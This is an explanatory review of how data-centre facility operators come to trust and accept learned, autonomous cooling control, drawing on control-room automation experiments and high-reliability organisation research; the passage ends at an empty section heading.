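# Operator trust and acceptance of autonomous control in data centres

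## Data-centre operators, autonomous control and the meaning of trust

A data centre is a building that houses computers, together with the electrical and cooling plant that keeps them running. The computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which chillers, pumps and fans must remove day and night. Conventional control software has long run this plant by fixed rules. Over the past decade or so, engineers have added software that learns from a site's own records and looks for better settings, and some of it acts without a person's approval. Many of the people responsible for the plant will not allow that. Researchers in psychology, management studies and control-room engineering have studied why, using words such as "trust" and "autonomy" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

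### The people in the building

Facility operators run the power and cooling. In The Straits Times' *Data centre ‘building doctor’* (2026), Keith Fong describes his job as a mechanical engineer at a Singapore site of STTGDC, a company with more than 100 data centres. Fong started on 12-hour shifts and is now one of four team leads in a department of 20. His team watches the monitoring systems, coordinates maintenance and answers alarms. He also walks more than 10,000 steps on a typical day, checking for hot patches and burning smells, so he may notice things about the plant that its sensors miss.

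System administrators run the computers and the software on them, and Fong begins by telling readers that this is not his job. At his site the two jobs also fall on either side of a commercial boundary. STTGDC sells colocation: it rents out space, power and cooling, and its tenants own the computers. An organisation with its own on-premises site employs both groups itself, while a cloud company runs everything and sells computing as a service. Above the shift teams, managers set budgets, buy control systems and sign service-level agreements, the contracts that fix the conditions a site must maintain. Vendors supply the chillers and the control software, and their warranties can depend on the site keeping to a maintenance schedule. (Industry reports often use "operator" for the company that runs a data centre, or for its managers. Here a facility operator is always a person who runs the plant.)

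People in the trade call this work "mission-critical", which for a shift engineer means that failure is unacceptable at any hour. "There must be no downtime at all," Fong told The Straits Times, and his team had blocked out 11 November, a large online shopping day, to avoid unnecessary maintenance or changes to the plant. Designers have the same priority. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* ranks reliability far above energy efficiency among the demands on a data centre. The cost of outages explains some of this caution. Nearly 20% of high-impact outages cost more than $1 million, according to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

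However, people also cause outages. *The impact of AI on data center operations (Part I)* (Smolaks, O'Brien and Bizo, 2024), by analysts at the Uptime Institute, an industry advisory and certification body, cites human error as a contributor to most data-centre outages. Keeping a person in charge therefore does not guarantee safety, and vendors of automation stress this point.

### One cooling decision, four ways

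Cooling control begins at the front of the computer racks, where sensors measure the temperature of the air entering the machines. The recommended range is 18 to 27°C, and NREL suggests a setpoint (the target a controller tries to hold) of roughly 25 to 26°C, which leaves some room for error. If a tenant starts a heavy job and the air in one aisle climbs to 27°C, the building management system, the conventional software that runs the plant, calculates the difference between the reading and the setpoint.

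The controller then has to turn that difference into an action. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) names proportional–integral–derivative control as a common method. The controller adds three terms: one for the size of the difference, one for its accumulation over time and one for how fast it is changing. It uses the sum to speed up a fan or open a valve that lets more chilled water into the air handler, the unit that cools the room's air. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) also describes control of fan speed and valve opening, and treats the servers' heat and the temperature of the arriving water as disturbances that the controller must compensate for. The warmed water returns to the chiller, a large refrigeration machine that removes the heat and commonly passes it to an outdoor cooling tower.

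Nobody approves any of these steps. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a person used to carry out, and the building management system has always met that definition. People still choose the setpoints. One of these is the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, which NREL advises keeping at about 13°C or higher. Raising it from 13 to 15°C reduces the chiller's workload, and in mild weather the cooling tower may be able to do part of the cooling alone. But with warmer water, valves open wider and fans run faster, which leaves less spare capacity if a pump fails. Savings also don't simply grow with temperature. If the air entering a server warms from 25 to 33°C, its internal fans may run 30% faster and draw more than twice the power, because fan power rises with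 the cube of speed. The best setting changes with the weather, the computing load and the state of the equipment, which is why a learning system might do better than a fixed rule.

Under conventional control, an engineer picks 13°C and the software holds it. In advisory mode, the learning system recommends 15°C and a facility operator decides. In the design by Zhang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University and the Chinese company Alibaba, the software generates several candidate actions and tests each in a digital twin, a simulation updated with live sensor readings. If a candidate would break a safety constraint, the software replaces it with the nearest setting that would not. Facility operators or control engineers can then review the simulated outcome and approve the best action, modify it or fall back on a more conservative strategy. This lets the operator consider facts the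 model lacks, such as that a contractor has dismantled the standby pump. It also adds work, because the usual control interval is only minutes long. At one decision every five minutes, a 12-hour shift would bring 144 decisions.

Under direct control, the system applies the 15°C setting itself, within its safety constraints. People supervise and can override it, and conventional rules take over as a fallback if it fails. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved its cooling from advice to direct control. This change can be technically small. In the algorithm published by Zhang and colleagues, the expert's check is a single line marked optional.

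The fourth case is a "lights out" site, which has no permanent staff and where Smolaks and colleagues expect autonomous tools to be especially useful. Analysts may still monitor such a site remotely. AFP's *Data centre command hub keeps AI up and running* (2026) describes analysts among digital maps and dashboards at the Singapore command centre of Digital Realty, a large data-centre company. A remote analyst can change the setpoint back to 13°C but cannot smell burning or turn a stuck valve, so fallback control has to run the site until somebody arrives. The learning system is also likely to be at its weakest in an emergency, because cautious, rule-based operation leaves records that cover a narrow range of situations. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025) gives thin coverage of operating conditions as a reason why such systems generalise poorly.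 Engineers therefore have technical grounds for doubting what the software would do in an emergency.

### Types and levels of automation

The word "autonomous" is too broad to capture these differences. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual framework for sorting them. It divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

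They use a ten-point scale for the decision function. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts on its own and always informs the person afterwards. At level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores people altogether. The chilled-water decision fits the model roughly as follows.

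| Mode | Acquiring and analysing information | Selecting the setpoint | Implementing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | Sensors and alarms; people interpret trends | Level 1: a person chooses | A person enters the value; the building management system holds it |
| Advisory mode | Software forecasts the effect of each option | Level 4, or level 5 if approval triggers the action | A person, or the software once a person approves |
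| Direct control with supervision | Software forecasts and monitors | Usually level 7; level 6 where staff get time to veto | Software, with override and fallback control |
| No staff on site | As above, without human rounds | Level 7 or 8, depending on what remote staff see | Software; physical repairs wait for a visit |

The first column of functions is highly automated even in advisory mode, and operators seem to object to it much less. The argument is mostly about the step from level 5 to level 7. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers judge such a step first by its effects on operators, including their workload, their awareness of what the plant is doing and the decay of skills they no longer practise, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

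The data-centre industry has its own scale, the Uptime Institute's five-level maturity model, which runs from basic monitoring to software that adjusts the whole site according to goals and rules. Its levels do not match those of the ten-point scale. Smolaks and colleagues report that the start-up Phaidra claims level 4 to 5 on the Uptime model for its cooling software, which means something close to full autonomy, whereas software at level 4 of the ten-point scale only makes a suggestion. The ten-point scale also does not account for who writes the safety constraints. Facility operators who set the limits themselves keep a good deal of control over a level 7 system, much more than operators who received the limits from a vendor.

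### Trust, reliance, acceptance and calibration

The managers of a colocation site might buy a cooling optimiser, renew the contract the following spring, and tell every shift to leave it on unless an alarm sounds. An engineer on the night shift might then leave it on even though she thinks it runs the water too warm.

The operator's company has accepted the optimiser, in that it adopted it and keeps using it. She relies on it, since it controls the plant for her whole shift. But she does not trust it, if trust means being willing to depend on something when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Her opinion alone cannot show whether her trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the optimiser's performance. She trusts the optimiser too little if it has kept the intake air within limits through hot weather and a pump failure, but her doubts may be about right if it has run only on mild nights.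 A researcher who counted hours under automatic control would conclude that she trusts it, while one who gave her a questionnaire would conclude that she does not.

Trust and acceptance tend to occur together. According to *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023), which deals with control centres, people are more likely to accept what they trust, and their trust keeps changing with time. The example of the night-shift engineer shows why the two terms are still not interchangeable.

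Her position has a precedent in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the standard account of trust at work. The paper notes that an employee may cooperate with a colleague she does not trust because a powerful manager backs the arrangement or because she has no alternative. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Predictability alone is not enough for trust, since employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news without trusting that boss.

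In their model, trust depends on three perceived qualities of the other party:

- Ability is competence within a particular domain. Someone may trust a colleague with analysis and not with an important customer.
- Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable.

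People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which counts most before there is any record to go on.

Mayer and colleagues argue that a person takes a risk only if trust exceeds perceived risk, which they define as the possible gains and losses that come from the situation and not from the other party. This fits data centres well. An engineer whose opinion of the optimiser has not changed in months may leave it running on an ordinary day but switch it off on 11 November because the stakes are higher. When she lets it run, the outcome can raise or lower her view of its ability and integrity. An engineer who never lets it run doesn't get this evidence.

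Mayer and colleagues also argue that strong organisational controls can hinder trust, because people credit good behaviour to the controls. Tight safety constraints on an autonomous cooling system make it less risky to switch on, but an engineer who sees it run well within them for a year learns little about how good the software's own decisions are.

How far the model applies to software is open to dispute, because it covers trust in a party that the truster perceives as acting "with volition". In the paper's example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Ability is easy to apply to a cooling optimiser, which may perform well on mild nights but poorly when restarting the plant after a power cut. Integrity might mean that it stays within its limits and does what the vendor promised. Benevolence is the hardest to apply, because an optimiser has no goodwill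 or ill will towards anyone. The engineer can still ask whose interests its target serves, since a system that minimises energy use saves her employer money while she answers for the alarms. On a strict reading of the model, she is then trusting or distrusting the managers and vendors who chose that target.

### How much evidence comes from facility operators

Very little research studies facility operators directly. Most technical work on learned cooling measures energy and temperature, and much of it is done in simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Zhang and colleagues name operator trust as a barrier to deployment, but they take this from an industry survey, and their main results are energy savings of up to 4.09% with no breach of service-level agreements.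 Industry surveys cover trust in AI, but their respondents are often managers. Fong's account is valuable for its detail, but he is one engineer at one company and was not discussing autonomous control.

The remaining evidence has to come from other groups. Experiments on simulated process plants come closest to the task, since participants manage temperatures and flows and choose between manual and automatic control, but they seldom risk losing a tenant or a job. Fieldwork in control rooms and other hazardous workplaces covers real shift teams under pressure, but mistakes there can kill, while in a data centre they more often lead to financial loss and disrupted service. System administrators serve the same customers as data-centre operators and deal with the same outages, but unlike facility operators, who rarely have a spare building, they can often test a change on a spare machine first.

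## Control-room experiments on trust since 1983

Chemical works, paper mills and power stations automated their control rooms long before data centres had learning software, and psychologists began to study the people who worked in them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short argument built on earlier studies, described a problem that researchers have worked on ever since. Bainbridge wrote that designers may see process operators, who run industrial plant from a control room, as unreliable and want to remove them. She added that designers make mistakes too, and that they leave to operators whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over, and that nobody can watch the system properly.

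### Lost practice and impossible monitoring

An experienced process operator can move a flow or temperature to a new value with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the plant swing around its target. Manual skill fades without use, so operators who have spent years watching an automatic system may control the plant like beginners again. They will find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. They usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

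Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way, because people retrieve best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person called in by an alarm has to act on very little information. This applies directly to a data centre without permanent staff, where the remote analyst may be looking after several sites when one fails.

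Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Monitoring therefore has to rely on alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make staff write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling coil slowly clogs, for example, the controller may open the valve a little further each week, keeping the air temperature normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to look for such unusual movements and to fail obviously.

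Learning software has also made supervision harder. When a computer weighs more variables than an operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

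Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched it to manual control. This is a single anecdote, but her explanation is plausible. Skill gives operators status and confidence that they can cope if they have to take over. Without that skill, the job is boring but carries great responsibility. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A plant that rarely needs intervention may need the most operator training, which is a problem for managers who automated to save money.

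### The simulated milk plant

Neville Moray and his students studied trust using a simulated dairy, which could fail without hurting anyone. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) describes a version in which raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the vat. The participant sets the flow and temperature of the steam by hand, but can either type in a target rate for the milk pump or switch it to automatic control. Like data-centre cooling, the task involves a temperature range, a heat exchanger and a choice between manual and automatic control.

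Muir and Moray reported the best-known experiments with this plant in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Six male engineering students first learned to run the plant well. The experimenters then introduced faults. In some sessions the pump's actual rate differed from the requested rate by a constant or varying amount, and in others the pump's display misreported the rate. Participants rated their trust after each run.

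Trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even an error that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to a separate automatic component. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they did not. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more, so a high level of trust becomes a problem if the system later fails.

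Muir had also proposed that trust in a machine grows as it does between romantic partners, who first find each other's behaviour predictable, then depend on each other's character, and finally have faith that the other will cope with new situations. The six students showed the reverse order, starting with faith. Other researchers have often cited this result, but it has not held up well. Jieun Lee, at the University of Tsukuba, repeated the experiment twice with Japanese students.

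| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students, 9 in the analysis | 6 women and 6 men studying engineering, 10 in the analysis |
| Errors that lowered overall trust | Pump control and display | Varying display errors | Varying display errors |
| Best predictor of trust, from early to late | Faith, dependability, predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |
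| Average score (share of milk pasteurised) | 97.3% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |

Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, describe the first replication as a failure to reproduce the original finding and call for more attempts. None of the three samples is large enough to settle the order of the stages. At some points in the first replication, ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely related that the analysis could hardly separate them. A data-centre manager therefore has no good reason to plan an introduction to new software around these stages.

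The display result is more robust, since varying display errors lowered trust in all three groups. Facility operators may therefore lose confidence in a cooling optimiser because of a drifting sensor, even if the optimiser controls the cooling well.

The relation between trust and use looks weaker than it did in 1996. In her first replication, Jieun Lee found a correlation of 0.31 between trust and time on automatic, based on 324 ratings from only nine people. Three ran the pump by hand throughout and three always left it on automatic, so much of the variation came from fixed habits. In the second replication the correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The share of time on automatic ranged from 12% to 64% across three groups of students doing much the same task. Nobody could use these figures to forecast how often a shift team will leave an optimiser running.

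### How trust falls and recovers

In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Moray used the same kind of plant to track trust from trial to trial. Participants could choose manual or automatic control and rated their trust as faults appeared and disappeared. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), extended the work to four experiments. A fault reduced trust for several trials, including some after the fault had gone.

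Lee and Moray described this with a time-series equation. In slightly simplified notation it is:

T(t) = a·T(t−1) + b₁·P(t) + b₂·P(t−1) + c₁·F(t) + c₂·F(t−1) + e(t)

T(t) is trust in the current trial and T(t−1) is trust in the previous trial. P is the plant's performance, such as the share of milk it pasteurises, and F is the size of the fault (zero if there is none). The coefficient a measures how much of the earlier trust carries over. The b coefficients weight current and previous performance, and the c coefficients, which are negative in the example below, weight current and previous faults. The term e(t) is random variation.

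Suppose trust runs from 0 to 10 and performance from 0 to 1. The following coefficients are illustrative and do not come from the experiment: a = 0.6, b₁ = 2.2, b₂ = 1.0, c₁ = −2.0 and c₂ = −0.5. Trust starts at a steady 8. In trial 1 a fault of size 1 occurs and performance drops to 0.8. Ignoring random variation, trust becomes 0.6 × 8 + 2.2 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 1 − 2.0 = 5.56. The fault then disappears.

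| Trial | Performance | Fault | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.7 |

Performance returns to normal in trial 2, but trust barely changes because the low trust, poor output and fault from trial 1 still affect it. Five trials after the fault, trust is still slightly below its starting level. Of the 2.4 points lost in trial 1, the drop in output accounts for only 0.4 and the fault itself for the other 2.0. This is consistent with Muir and Moray's finding that people rate a system lower for errors that do no damage.

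In Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 experiment, trust was lowest when a lasting fault first appeared, then rose while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. One likely reason is that people learn what is wrong and work around it. The equation can reproduce this partial recovery only if performance has enough weight relative to the fault. With the coefficients above, a permanent fault would drive trust below 2 even at full output.

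Other experiments have found that trust recovers fully. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, studied drivers in a simulated automated car that occasionally asked them to take the wheel. Their trust dipped after such a request, then went on rising as the car drove without error. However, the car warned drivers when it reached its limits, unlike a pump that silently delivers the wrong flow. Facility operators may regain trust more readily in an optimiser that hands control back with a clear alarm than in one that lets the temperature drift.

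The equation also depends on evenly spaced trials. A data centre may have two serious cooling faults in a year, with thousands of uneventful control decisions between them. The experiments do not show whether trust recovers with each good decision, with each quiet month, or only after the system handles another difficult event.

### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray followed up in 1994 with an experiment on how people choose between manual and automatic control. Participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. In general, they used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and manual control otherwise. A time-series model that combined both ratings with each person's bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers.

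By this account, two facility operators who trust an optimiser equally can treat it differently. Suppose both rate their trust at 7 out of 10. An engineer with 20 years on the site who rates her own ability to control the plant at 9 will tend to switch the optimiser off, while a new colleague who rates his at 5 will tend to leave it on. Better software may not change the engineer's choice unless she comes to believe that it does the job better than she does. Her self-confidence can also be misplaced, because Bainbridge's argument implies that manual skill declines under automatic control, and she may not notice the decline until she needs the skill.

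The second Japanese replication only partly supports this. In 49 of its 90 sessions, participants rated their self-confidence above their trust in the pump. They made an average of 45 manual adjustments in those sessions, compared with 19 in the sessions where trust was higher. But the share of time on automatic differed little, at 25% and 31% respectively. In 35 of the 49 sessions, participants also said they trusted the pump, so people can evidently trust a controller and still prefer to run the plant themselves.

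Workload also affects whether operators leave control to the computer. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that people let a computer do most of the work when the load was light, but often overrode it when the load was heavy. If facility operators do the same, an optimiser's record will come mostly from periods of light load.

Responsibility may explain some of these overrides. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let participants hand over the pump of a simulated pasteuriser either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same software ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted the decision to hand over more strongly when participants thought they were dealing with automation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), report that this may be because people feel they share responsibility with a human partner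 but carry it alone with a machine. A shift engineer who will have to explain an outage to a tenant is in much the same position as the participants who thought they were dealing with automation.

### Misuse, disuse and well-founded trust

Operators can trust automation too much or too little. In *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as relying on automation when one should not, and disuse as rejecting automation that would have helped. (Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effects on the people who do the remaining work.) Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for a day before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of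 their benefit. In a data centre, leaving an optimiser in charge after its main temperature sensor has failed would be misuse, and switching it off all summer when it would have kept every aisle within limits would be disuse.

Lee and See's review is the standard account of how trust relates to these errors. They define trust as an attitude, which comes before the willingness to be vulnerable that Mayer and colleagues call trust. An operator's beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, which shapes the intention to rely on the automation. Circumstances then determine whether the operator acts on that intention. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

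They sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why it was designed and whether people use it for that purpose. For a cooling optimiser, these grounds might be a year of temperatures within limits, an understanding of how it predicts the effect of a warmer setpoint, and the knowledge that its designers put protecting the servers ahead of saving energy. The three grounds correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model, except that purpose refers to the designers' intentions rather than the machine's.

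Lee and See argue that trust with several grounds is more robust than trust with one. This is a problem for learned controllers because few facility operators can follow how a neural network arrives at a setpoint, so its process gives them little reason to trust it. They have to rely on the system's record, which one bad night can damage, and on what the vendor tells them about the system's aims.

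Calibration, the match between trust and capability, is one of several measures of whether trust is well founded. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who rates their trust in a poor controller at 6 out of 10 and in an excellent one at 7 has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. An operator with high specificity might leave the optimiser in charge of fan speeds, take over the chillers, and switch everything to fallback control during a restart after a power cut. A single question about whether staff trust "the AI" would not measure any of these properties.

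People who trust automation readily can still monitor it well. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may adjust their trust better, though they present this as a question for further research. They also report that pilots, who are used to automation, relied on it more than students did. The student experiments may therefore underestimate how much working operators will rely on a system.

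### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more a system does by itself, the worse people will cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, since a taller tree falls harder. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues examined it in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it takes over later functions in Parasuraman and colleagues' sequence, which runs from acquiring information to carrying out actions, or if it performs a function at a higher level. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

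The harm was greatest once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Software in advisory mode already selects actions, because it recommends a setpoint. Managers who keep a cooling system in advisory mode for safety may therefore be incurring some of the harm they hope to avoid. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) note in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* that software that gathers or analyses information can improve people's performance even when it is only about 70% reliable, whereas the value of software that recommends or takes actions depends more on how well people calibrate their trust.

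Jamieson and Skraaning disputed the trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They studied licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the pattern the meta-analysis predicted. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to professionals in complex plants. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

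Both sides have a point. Licensed operators work in crews and practise emergencies on simulators, so they may keep the skills that Bainbridge expected people to lose. Experiments with professionals also tend to be small, so they can easily miss a real effect. Facility operators fall between the two groups. They know their plant far better than a student knows a simulated dairy, but they have no equivalent of a nuclear licence or its compulsory simulator training. For now, it would be prudent to assume that the trade-off exists at any site where staff no longer practise manual control.

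More automation can also reduce trust directly when it overrides people's actions. In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023), 324 online participants used a simulated smart home that sometimes reversed their actions, for instance by turning off a light they had just turned on. Such conflicts lowered trust and acceptance more at higher levels of automation. The stakes in the simulation were trivial, but similar conflicts are familiar in plant control. An engineer may lower a setpoint because she knows about a repair, and a few minutes later the optimiser raises it again. A system that held her override until she released it would avoid the conflict.

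### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Showing people why the system acts and how certain its decisions are may correct misplaced trust, but it can also make the system less efficient. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it must use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if other methods are technically more efficient. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made results worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well.

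Later experiments had similar results. Akash and colleagues review studies in which more information about a system raised trust but also took longer to process and added to mental workload. Information that people could not interpret or act on could lower trust. In their own experiment, participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen with advice from a robot. Each search took about seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light armour, but meeting a gunman in light armour added another 20 seconds. Light armour therefore saved time on average only if the chance of a gunman was below one in five, so participants had a reason to care how certain the robot was. One version of the robot gave only its finding and a recommendation, and others added more detail, such as a bar showing the level of danger.

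Akash and colleagues estimated participants' trust and workload from their choices and response times, then built a controller that adjusted the amount of detail displayed to match these estimates. Teams of people and software performed best with this adaptive display. In a data centre, such a controller would show an operator a full forecast on a quiet shift and a much shorter message during an alarm. However, the participants were making quick decisions in a kind of game, so the same timings may not suit a chiller plant.

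In *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2017), Zhou, Arshad and colleagues in Sydney asked 42 people to make decisions using predictions of burst water pipes, and varied both the uncertainty displayed and the participants' mental load. Showing uncertainty increased trust when the load was low but decreased it when the load was high. The same error bars could therefore increase a facility operator's trust in the system during a quiet night shift and reduce it during a pump failure. The study measured trust, so it doesn't show whether the lower trust under high load was a mistake or a sensible response to information that people had no time to weigh.

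Research on newer AI systems has found a similarly modest benefit. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This supports the older work on process as a basis for trust. It does not show that explanations make trust better calibrated, because a persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation raises trust when the operator should reject the recommendation.

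*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader meta-analysis, raises doubts about advisory mode itself. It compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone in 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI but to make results worse when the AI was better, which suggests that people often could not tell when to defer to it. If an optimiser already chooses better setpoints than the staff do, asking them to approve each one may therefore lose some of the savings. However, average accuracy is an incomplete test for a data centre, because an operator's veto is most valuable in rare cases such as the dismantled standby pump.

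## Field studies of organisations that must not fail, since 1984

Most experiments on trust put one person in front of one machine for a few hours, but control-room staff may work with the same automation for years. They work in shift teams and learn from colleagues which alarms matter and which displays to doubt. Social scientists began to study such workplaces closely in the 1980s. At first they were less interested in trust than in whether any organisation could run hazardous technology for decades without a disaster, and they disagreed.

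### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought some technologies would produce disasters however well people ran them. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) deals at length with Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control panel indicated it was closed because the light responded to the command sent to the valve, not to the valve's actual position. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the blog essay *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

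Perrow's argument depends on two properties of a technology. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. Parts may interact just because they are close together. In one of his cases, a tanker on the Mississippi scraped a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place, and the gash happened to open next to the pump room, where oil seeped in. The other property is tight coupling, which means that steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can work out what it is. Data centres can be tightly coupled after a power cut, when batteries keep the servers running and producing heat while the chillers are still restarting.

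Perrow expected a serious accident sooner or later in any technology with both properties. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Backup equipment is only a partial remedy, because it adds parts that can interact, and it may fail from the same cause as the equipment it protects. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. Engineers had considered this impossible, so nobody had trained for it. The crew steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The case supports Perrow's view of redundancy, but it also shows that skilled people can save lives when a design fails.

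### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations where an error could be catastrophic but seldom was. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of an anaesthesia safety foundation, they began with an air-traffic control centre, a commercial nuclear plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

Researchers found that these organisations kept spare equipment and had people check each other's work. Staff treated small errors and near misses as warnings, even when they caused no harm. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor could stop operations. Under the same rule, a data centre technician who smelled burning could switch the cooling to fallback control without first ringing a manager.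 Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, later helped reduce the findings to five principles: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise.

Organisations that must not fail did not always need staff with long experience. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts observed in 1987 that electrical utilities and air-traffic control relied on careful selection, long training and stable teams. But the Navy performed very well with young, inexperienced crews, although half of its officers left each year and a ship had to rebuild its working organisation about every 18 months. Procedures and constant training evidently preserved knowledge that would otherwise have been lost when people left. If so, a new facility operator's trust in an optimiser may come largely from what the team teaches, well before they have experience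 of their own.

The research has two weaknesses. Researchers selected organisations for their success, so they could not establish which habits caused it; less reliable organisations might have had some of the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that they also studied only parts of organisations. Flight operations, for example, are one of an aircraft carrier's many jobs, which include navigation, supply and feeding 6,000 people. In *Networked reliability*, de Bruijne compiled nine conditions from the literature, among them redundancy, flexible decision-making and training for the worst case. He added that the researchers had never agreed on a definitive list and did not offer the conditions as a recipe.

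### Where they disagree about automation

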